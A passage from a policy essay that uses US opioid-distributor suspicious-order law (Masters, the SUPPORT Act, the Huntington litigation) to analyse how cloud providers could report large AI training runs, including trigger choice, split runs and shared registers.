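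The outcome depended on how sure a distributor has to be before it reports. The DEA's administrative judge thought Masters had to report a held order only if its staff decided that the pharmacy was probably diverting drugs, and found that it had failed to do so once. The head of the agency disagreed because a suspicion needs much less evidence than a probability, and by that standard Masters had failed to report hundreds of times.

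The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the agency's decision in June 2017. Under Pillard's opinion, an order of unusual size, frequency or pattern is suspicious unless the distributor dispels the suspicion. The distributor can report the order and refuse to ship it, in which case it need not investigate. If it wants to ship the order without a report, it must first:

- ask the pharmacy for an explanation and write it down;
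- check the explanation against other evidence, including a list of the drugs the pharmacy has recently dispensed;
- investigate further if the explanation conflicts with what it already knows;
- resolve every red flag that made the order suspicious.

Masters often did much less. One pharmacy, City View, said it needed large amounts of oxycodone because it served two small nursing homes and was near a medical center. Masters' staff did not record the homes' names or how many people lived in them. Another, Medical Plaza, said it was in a building with 60 doctors, and nobody asked whether those doctors would prescribe strong opioids. Employees shipped some orders "with reservation", which suggests they did not believe the explanations.

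The distributors also deleted some held orders, or reduced them to a normal size and then filled them. This may have kept some pills off the market, but it hid from the DEA that the pharmacies had tried to buy more.

Masters had much more information than the number of pills its customers ordered. Englewood Specialty Pharmacy told it that 30% of the prescriptions it filled were for controlled drugs, but the pharmacy's own records showed nearly 70%. Customers at The Drug Shoppe paid cash for 85% of their controlled-drug prescriptions. Medical Plaza bought oxycodone from Masters for $39 when insurers paid $32 for it, so it was unclear how the pharmacy made a profit. Masters was able to get these facts without seeing any patients, by asking its customers and looking at its own prices.

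A comment in the National Law Review expressed doubt that the DEA would benefit from the additional reports that distributors would file after the ruling. That doubt is reasonable for a limit as sensitive as Masters', since banks' experience shows that a vague duty easily leads to over-reporting. The ruling also gives a distributor a reason to hold fewer orders, because it must either report or properly investigate each order that its software holds.

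### The total that each distributor could not see

Even a careful distributor could see only its own sales. If a pharmacy bought 10,000 pills a month from each of three distributors, none of them would see anything unusual, though the pharmacy was receiving 30,000 pills a month.

The DEA could see total shipments because manufacturers and distributors report their opioid sales to its ARCOS database. According to Keenan, all distributors together shipped 122.1 pills per resident to Cabell County and Huntington between 2006 and 2014. Each company could see only its own shipments. This is only a partial excuse for the three large distributors, because they shipped most of the pills and had already held many of the orders under their own limits.

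The SUPPORT Act of 2018 put the duty to report suspicious orders into the US Code (*Suspicious orders*, 2022) and required the DEA to set up a central database for the reports, which distributors had previously sent to the agency's local offices. The database opened on 23 October 2019 (Brody, 2024, *DEA*), and a report filed there satisfies the duty, according to DEA's *Suspicious Orders Report System (SORS)*. Investigators no longer have to ask several offices for reports about the same pharmacy.

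The Act also requires the DEA to tell distributors, at least once a quarter, how many distributors supply each pharmacy and how much of each opioid the pharmacy received in total. Distributors are responsible for reviewing these figures, so they cannot protect themselves by not reading them. In the example, each company would learn that the pharmacy has three suppliers and buys 30,000 pills a month.

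The figures do not name the other suppliers, which gives competitors some protection. But if a pharmacy has only two suppliers, each can subtract its own sales from the total to learn how much the other sold. The figures also arrive late. The DEA has about a month after each quarter ends to release them, so a distributor might not learn about a January purchase until the end of April.

Neither Masters nor the Huntington case shows how well this works, because the shipments in both came before the Act. A fall in opioid sales since 2018 would not prove that it works, because doctors have also become more cautious about prescribing.

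The DEA tried to clarify the duty in *Suspicious Orders of Controlled Substances* (2020), a draft rule that would have given distributors seven days to investigate an order they wanted to ship. The agency does not appear to have issued a final version. Distributors still have to work from the 1971 description, the statute and decisions such as Masters.

### Who answers for the pills in Huntington

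Cabell County and the city of Huntington, in West Virginia, sued AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal and McKesson in 2017. By then, more than a tenth of the area's nearly 150,000 residents were or had been addicted to opioids. The three companies agreed to pay up to $21 billion to settle similar claims across the country, but communities in West Virginia stayed out, hoping to recover more, according to Carrier Management (2025).

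The county and city claimed that the distributors had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a public right. They asked for a $2.5 billion programme of prevention and treatment. After a trial in 2021 with 70 witnesses, Judge David Faber ruled for the distributors. He held that the Controlled Substances Act required them only to guard against pharmacies that were effectively part of the illegal market.

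The appeals court set this ruling aside in October 2025 because it found no such limit in the Act. According to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight (2025), the court said that a distributor must review each order, report suspicious ones and withhold them until it has investigated. A panel of West Virginia judges had already held in 2022 that a distributor may not ship a suspicious order until it finds that diversion is unlikely (West Virginia Judiciary, 2022).

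Faber ruled for the distributors again on 18 November 2026. He reasoned that most doctors had prescribed opioids in good faith, and that distributors "did not see individual prescriptions" but only bulk orders from pharmacies (Jenkins, 2026, *Judge rules against Cabell-Huntington again in lawsuit against Big 3 opioid distributors*). He therefore did not consider the volume they shipped unreasonable in itself. He also found no proof that anyone had diverted the drugs while the distributors controlled them (Varona, 2026, *Opioid Sellers Prevail Again In W.Va. After 4th Circ. Reversal*). The plaintiffs plan to appeal.

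Faber's point about prescriptions is true but incomplete. In some years the top 1% of prescribers in Cabell County accounted for more than 40% of the opioid pills prescribed there. Two doctors together prescribed more than 24 million pills in the county over their careers, and both lost their licences for excessive prescribing. A data expert testified that the distributors had access to dispensing records that would have identified such doctors, and one pharmacy had emailed AmerisourceBergen a list that included the two who lost their licences.

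The plaintiffs have more difficulty showing what would have happened if the distributors had fully complied with the law. If AmerisourceBergen had reported all 775 orders, the effect would have depended on what the DEA did with the reports. Refusing to ship the orders would have had a more direct effect, but it would also have kept some pills from patients with good-faith prescriptions.

A court was harder on a company that fills prescriptions itself. On 5 November 2026 a judge in Washington State ordered Albertsons, a supermarket chain with pharmacies, to pay $900 million, according to Raymond's *Albertsons must pay $900 million for fueling opioid epidemic in Washington state*. Its pharmacists had dispensed more than 5.5 million pills prescribed by five people whose licences the authorities later suspended. The two cases arose under different state laws, so the contrast doesn't prove that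 the outcomes differed because Albertsons could see the prescriptions.

### What carries over to compute

Egan and Heim used banks as their model for overseeing compute. The comparison to drug distributors goes beyond their proposal and fits only part of the problem.

A distributor can estimate how many opioids a pharmacy should need by looking at the local population, the pharmacy's past orders and the orders of similar pharmacies. A new AI company has no past orders, and its users may live anywhere. It may rent no chips in March, then raise money and rent 4,000 H100s in April.

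AmerisourceBergen's formula would therefore work badly for chips. A start-up that had averaged 500 H100s would have a limit of 1,500, so its first large contract would trigger an alert. A laboratory that had rented 60,000 for the past four months could add 100,000 and stay below its limit of 180,000. The cloud company would investigate ordinary growth at small firms while overlooking the customers most able to train a frontier model. A fixed threshold is better for finding those customers, though a sudden jump in a small account's use might still help the company notice a stolen account.

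The Masters standard for checking explanations would apply better to compute, because it does not depend on a baseline. SB 1047 would have required operators to assess what a customer intended to do, but it did not specify how carefully. Suppose a reseller says it will divide 4,000 chips among fifty start-ups. A cloud company that followed Masters would ask for the names, check that the firms exist and compare the answer with its own readings. If traffic between the machines suggested that all 4,000 chips were working on one job, the company would have to ask again.

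Returning totals to compute providers would be harder than returning them to drug distributors. The DEA can add up a pharmacy's purchases because every distributor identifies the pharmacy by the same registration and address. An AI company can rent from three cloud companies through three subsidiaries, and a government that received all three contracts might not realise they were with the same customer.

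## Choosing the trigger when use is unknown

A government that wants cloud companies to report very large training runs must choose a trigger that the companies can apply without seeing the training. The trigger can depend on the most compute a contract could deliver, the compute it would deliver at typical utilisation, or what the provider knows about the customer's plans.

A hypothetical example shows how the errors differ. Suppose cloud companies hold 1,000 large contracts, 200 of which could reach the legal threshold if the chips ran at full speed for the whole contract. Developers carry out 35 training runs that exceed the threshold. Thirty of these runs each take place under a single contract, and developers split each of the other five among several providers.

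| Trigger | Reports | Correct | Needless | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum capacity | 200 | 30 | 170 | 5 |
| Capacity at 40% utilisation | 90 | 27 | 63 | 8 |
| Provider's knowledge | 15 | 14 | 1 | 21 |

The maximum-capacity trigger catches every run that takes place under one contract, because no customer can exceed the chips' maximum capacity. The provider has to calculate that capacity using the chips' speed in the fastest number format the customer might train in. The trigger also catches 170 customers who serve finished models, simulate the weather, train several smaller models or leave many of their chips idle.

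Assuming 40% utilisation cuts the reports by more than half, because it removes contracts that could reach the threshold only at a speed few jobs achieve. But it misses three single-contract runs whose developers exceeded 40% utilisation or trained in 8-bit arithmetic. Most of the remaining reports are still needless, because a utilisation figure does not show what the chips are used for. The law would also have to specify the percentage, or providers would choose their own.

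Under the knowledge trigger, providers report the 14 customers who told them about a run above the threshold, and one who planned such a run but stopped early. The other 16 single-contract runs go unreported because the customers said nothing and the providers didn't ask. These figures depend on how people behave, so they could change even if the contracts stayed the same. For example, providers would miss more runs if they asked fewer questions. If the law presumed knowledge whenever a customer refused to answer, as the November 2026 chip rule does for suppliers, providers would report more of the 16 runs, but also more innocent customers.

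### Weighing needless reports against missed runs

The best trigger depends on how much worse it is to miss a run than to file a needless report. If a needless report costs one unit and a missed run costs *k* units, the total costs are:

- maximum capacity: 170 + 5*k*;
- 40% utilisation: 63 + 8*k*;
- provider's knowledge: 1 + 21*k*.

The knowledge trigger is best if a missed run is less than about five times as bad as a needless report. The 40% trigger is best if it is between about five and about 36 times as bad, and the maximum-capacity trigger is best above that.

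If a needless report costs $1,000 in staff time, the maximum-capacity trigger is worth using if a missed run would do more than about $36,000 of harm. Any government that thinks frontier training dangerous enough to regulate would surely put the harm higher. But if the trigger instead led to a 30-day licence review that left 60,000 H100s idle, the provider would lose $216 million in rent at $5 a chip-hour. A missed run would then have to do about $7.7 billion of harm to justify such a broad trigger. A broad trigger is therefore much better suited to reporting than to licensing.

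Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, also prefer unnecessary inspections to missed training runs. They reason that there would be few inspections because few companies can afford to train a frontier model. That argument holds for a high threshold, but less well for the much lower reporting threshold they propose for finding training runs that have been split up.

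A law could also set one trigger for keeping records and another for reporting. Providers could keep a file on all 200 customers, as SB 1047 would have required, and report only the 90 who would be above the threshold at 40% utilisation. The government would not hear about the three more efficient runs at first, but if it later suspected one of those developers, it could ask for the file.

### Runs divided among providers

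All three triggers miss the five divided runs because each provider counts only its own share. More accurate estimates from each provider would not help.

A developer can split a training run over time by training at one provider, saving the model and continuing at another. Seferis and Fist consider this the simplest and most economical method because the training hardly changes. A developer can also use several providers at once, with their machines exchanging updates to the model as they train.

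Many developers have innocent reasons to divide a training run among providers. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training a model of the same name, describes using several cloud providers and moving quickly between regions as capacity became available. Few places could supply enough connected machines at an acceptable price, and those places changed. The banking offence of structuring depends on the customer's intent to avoid a report. A compute rule should instead add up divided runs whatever the reason, and leave intent until later.

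Training at several sites at once is technically harder, but *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) finds that newer methods, which exchange data less often, have made it significantly more feasible. The paper says it is uncertain how likely anyone is to use them to avoid a rule. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that such methods could allow frontier-scale training without a large data center, which many proposals assume developers need. The experiments that Seferis and Fist cite cut communication about 500-fold, but they were far below frontier scale, using four servers with eight chips each and models of up to a billion parameters.

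### A shared register

To find a divided run, somebody has to add up what a customer rents from different providers. Seferis and Fist would have providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using customer identifiers in place of legal names. Their method has four steps:

1. The provider asks the customer what the job is. If the customer says training, the provider labels it as training.
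2. Otherwise, the provider compares the job's theoretical operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines with three limits. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above one or two as potential training.
3. The body that receives the reports adds up the customer's successive jobs, along with simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data.
4. If the combined operations or speed exceed a limit, inspectors take a closer look.

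The speed limit is meant to be so low that a developer who stayed under it would need three or four years to train a frontier model. Seferis and Fist argue that the rest of the field would have built better models by then.

Seferis and Fist suggest a first limit of 10^24 operations for individual jobs when the legal threshold is 10^26. If a developer divides a run above 10^26 into ten equal parts, each part is above 10^25, and if it divides the run into a hundred, each is above 10^24. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can support frontier training, so a limit of 10^25 would catch any equal division among them, provided each provider combined all of a customer's accounts. But in an uneven division, some parts could fall below that limit and go unreported, making the register's total too low.

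The lower line has a different drawback, which is that it would produce many more reports. About 130 H100s running at their full 16-bit speed could reach 10^24 operations in 90 days, under a contract worth roughly $1.4 million. Many ordinary start-ups spend that much. In the invented example, suppose 600 of the 1,000 contracts could reach the lower line. It would then produce 400 more reports than the maximum-capacity trigger and catch five more runs. That seems acceptable if a computer adds up the figures and officials open a file only when a total is high, but not if officials investigate every report.

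MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* makes a related argument about a treaty that would restrict large-scale training. A tighter limit on unregistered machines would force a secret project to use more of them. The project would then have to hide more purchases and rely on more technicians to keep quiet.

A register would also produce false alarms. A company that trained twenty unrelated models in a year, each with 6×10^24 operations, would reach a total of 1.2×10^26 without training any model near the threshold. Under the proposed method, an inspector would then have to check whether each of the company's models built on the one before.

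Seferis and Fist did not test their method on real or simulated provider records, so their conclusion that detection is likely feasible rests on their assumptions. Their argument is fairly strong for runs divided over time, because a customer can add misleading activity to a job but cannot reduce the computing that training needs. Rahman and Tajdari object that detection fails if customers can disguise training from each provider. This objection is weaker against limits based on capacity, which the provider can read from its own contracts, but inspectors would still need a classifier or the customer's cooperation to clear innocent customers.

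The argument is weaker for simultaneous training, because the register would have to show that jobs at different providers are exchanging data. Seferis and Fist concede that the method would fail if sites could train almost independently. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* reports that INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Each exchange can still be large, since a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. But a provider that sees a large transfer leave its network may not know that another provider received it, so the two would have to compare records.

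### Identifiers and who holds the list

A register can add up a customer's contracts only if every provider uses the same identifier for that customer. A public body would have to issue the identifiers, as the DEA does for pharmacies, and link subsidiaries to their parents. The register would still fail to combine the contracts of two companies with different owners that secretly worked on one model. Resellers would also have to report, or the register would attribute all their capacity to them rather than to their customers.

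Egan and Heim suggested in 2023 that providers could share information directly with each other. US antitrust law may restrict this, although the government has said that a well-designed exchange of information about cybersecurity threats is unlikely to be a problem. Egan and Heim also pointed to private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. On its own, the method would show that a customer rents from both companies, but not how much it rents in total.

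A government register would keep competitors from seeing each other's customers, but the government would hold a list of who is renting how much compute, and where. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that a single employee who moved from the regulator to a competing firm could cause substantial commercial and security harm. One way to limit the risk is to tell providers as little as possible. The DEA gives distributors each pharmacy's total purchases, but the government could run a compute register that only tells a provider to ask a particular customer for more information.

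A national register would not cover providers in other countries unless their governments joined it. Seferis and Fist see this political coordination as the main obstacle, since providers already collect most of the data needed.

### What the total should include

A register is of little use if the law doesn't count training done in stages. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to improve a model while using less of the compute that a threshold counts. None involves dividing a run among providers, but one also splits training into parts that are each below the threshold. A developer trains a model with 6×10^25 operations, then fine-tunes it on general data with another 6×10^25. The total is above 10^26, but Order 14110 did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. Under SB 1047 it apparently would not have counted, because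 the original model was below the threshold. The AI Act adds the compute from both stages together.

Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, so that thousands of small adjustments don't matter. They took this figure from a formula for how a model's error falls as training compute grows. To reduce the error by 2%, roughly the smallest change they could distinguish from chance, a developer needs

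0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the compute, or 14.4% more, which they rounded up. The formula describes training from scratch, so it is only a rough guide to fine-tuning. A provider would also need to know how much compute went into the original model, which its records do not show.

The other three methods are harder still for a provider to recognise:

- A new model can learn from an existing one, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate can reduce the compute needed by up to about ten times.
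- A developer can enlarge an existing model instead of starting again, saving 20% to 76%.
- A developer can spend 100 to 1,000 times more compute than usual when the model answers questions, which can replace about 99% of the training compute.

They want thresholds to account for these savings, although they admit that the estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. A provider cannot tell whether a customer started with an existing model, so it could allow for a tenfold saving only by reporting every customer who reaches a tenth of the threshold. A register that collected reports from 10^25 upwards for a 10^26 threshold would already include these customers.

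### Ways to fill in the missing facts

A broader trigger gives governments more contracts to review but does not supply the missing facts about them. Governments could seek those facts in five ways, all of which leave some gaps.

| Method | Unknowns it could settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's attestation | Purpose, compute rented elsewhere, the customer's own customers | The customer can lie |
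| Range, with use marked "unknown" | None; it shows how large the uncertainty is | Gives officials less to act on |
| Correction after the contract | Actual hours, and utilisation if the provider measured it | Comes late |
| Matching with developers' reports | Purpose, one run or many, compute rented elsewhere | Some developers stay silent |
| Chip-based or cryptographic proof | Utilisation, one run or many, some facts about purpose | Untested on frontier runs |

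**Attestation.** Heim and colleagues would have providers check customers' declarations against readings from the machines. Seferis and Fist use declarations more cautiously. A provider would believe a customer who says it is training, but would still apply the three limits to one who says it isn't. This is sensible because a customer has little reason to claim falsely that its work is reportable.

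Neither paper works out what should happen to a customer who lies. The customer should be liable, since Commerce's 2024 draft would have made providers certify facts they could not check. A precise question would also help, such as whether the customer will use the chips to train a model whose total compute, including chips rented elsewhere, will exceed 10^26 operations. Export rules already rely on customers' statements, but nobody appears to have measured how often compute customers tell the truth.

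A customer that answers honestly reveals its plans to the provider, which may be a competitor because some cloud companies develop their own models. The customer could avoid this by sending its statement directly to the government and giving the provider only a receipt, but then the provider could not compare the statement with its own readings.

A provider could report a range for the compute and list the use as unknown, rather than guess. For 4,000 H100s rented for 90 days, it could give a ceiling of 6.2×10^25 operations in 8-bit arithmetic and an estimate of 6.2×10^24 for a 16-bit job at 20% utilisation. The ceiling is ten times the estimate, and an official who saw only one of them would not know how uncertain it was.

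Neither Commerce's draft nor SB 1047 provided for such a report, although the report's upper figure is the same kind of bound that Heim and colleagues use. There is no technical obstacle to such a report. It discloses less than any of the other methods, and a provider could honestly certify it as true and complete. The form should record whether each figure came from the contract, the customer or the machines, so that an official doesn't mistake an assumption for a measurement.

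The provider could correct its reporting when the contract ends, because by then it knows how many chip-hours the customer used and may have months of readings. It could withdraw a report if the customer left too early to have reached the threshold, or file one if the customer extended a contract that had looked too small to matter.

The closest existing practice to correcting a report later is the running estimate that the European Commission asks developers to keep. Nothing comparable has yet applied to cloud companies. A correction based on billing records would add little to the first report, while one based on machine readings would reveal more about how the customer works. A correction would also come too late to influence the training run, though it could still arrive before the model's release, since many models are not released until months after training.

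*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes reporting by both cloud companies and developers, combined with other checks such as outside audits. Executive Order 14110 would have produced both kinds of report, but Commerce never finished the permanent rules for either, so nobody has seen how well the cloud companies' reports would match the developers'.

Developers report on models and providers report on contracts, so to make the reports comparable, a developer would need to list each provider it used, with dates and chip-hours. Suppose a developer reports a run of 1.2×10^26 operations at 40% utilisation, which takes about 84 million H100-hours, and lists 50 million at one provider and 34 million at another. If a third provider reports another 40 million for the same customer, the government can ask what they were for, though the developer may just have been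 serving its previous model.

In the example of 1,000 contracts, suppose developers report 25 of the 30 single-contract runs and three of the five divided ones. Under the maximum-capacity trigger, 25 of the 200 provider reports then match a developer's report. The other 175 cover the five undeclared single-contract runs and 170 customers who did nothing reportable, so an unmatched report is only weak evidence against a customer.

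The knowledge trigger would probably do worse here. Developers who hide a run from the government are unlikely to tell their cloud company, so most of the 14 correct reports would cover runs the government already knew about. A capacity report doesn't depend on the developer's honesty, so it is a much better check on developers who have to report their own training.

Attestations would make the 175 unmatched reports easier to handle. If officials inspected ten of the customers in these reports at random, they would have about one chance in four of finding at least one of the five undeclared runs. Each customer who had lied would have about a 6% chance of being inspected. To deter a company that considers only money, officials would need to set the penalty at about 18 times what the company gains by lying, or use the provider's readings to choose whom to inspect.

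Matching costs more confidentiality than the other reports do, because it brings a developer's training plans and its suppliers together in one government file.

A chip could count its own operations and sign the result with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key could then check which chip produced the record. Cryptographic proofs can also show that a computation met some condition without revealing its data, but producing one takes far more computation than the original task.

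Heim and colleagues proposed using confidential computing for such proofs. Their 2024 paper, according to Seferis and Fist, held that the necessary technology already existed but would take two to four years to build into AI chips. Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated such a proof for a frontier training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* criticises the main policy proposals for assuming that hardware controls are feasible without showing that they are.

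Cloud companies may not need tamper-proof chips to monitor ordinary customers. As Rahman and Tajdari point out, a customer who rents a machine doesn't control its hardware or underlying system software. A data center's operator does, and could switch off the counters or send false readings. Proof from the chip therefore matters most when a cloud company trains its own models, or when a government does not trust the company that runs the machines.

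Signed records could establish utilisation precisely. They might also help identify runs divided over time, if each record contained a digital fingerprint of the model at the start and end of a job. If the fingerprint at the end of one provider's job matched the one at the start of another's, that would show that the second job continued the first. But different fingerprints would not show that the jobs were unrelated, since changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint. The customer would also have to prove where its starting model came from.

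Chip-based proof could reveal less than an inspection, because the government would receive only the answer to its question. But somebody would have to manage the keys and store the records, and a mistake could expose many customers at once. Even a perfect count of operations would not show what the model can do. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that many properties of frontier models are hard to verify directly, even for the companies that develop them. If a reseller's customer did the training, the chip could certify every operation without identifying that customer.
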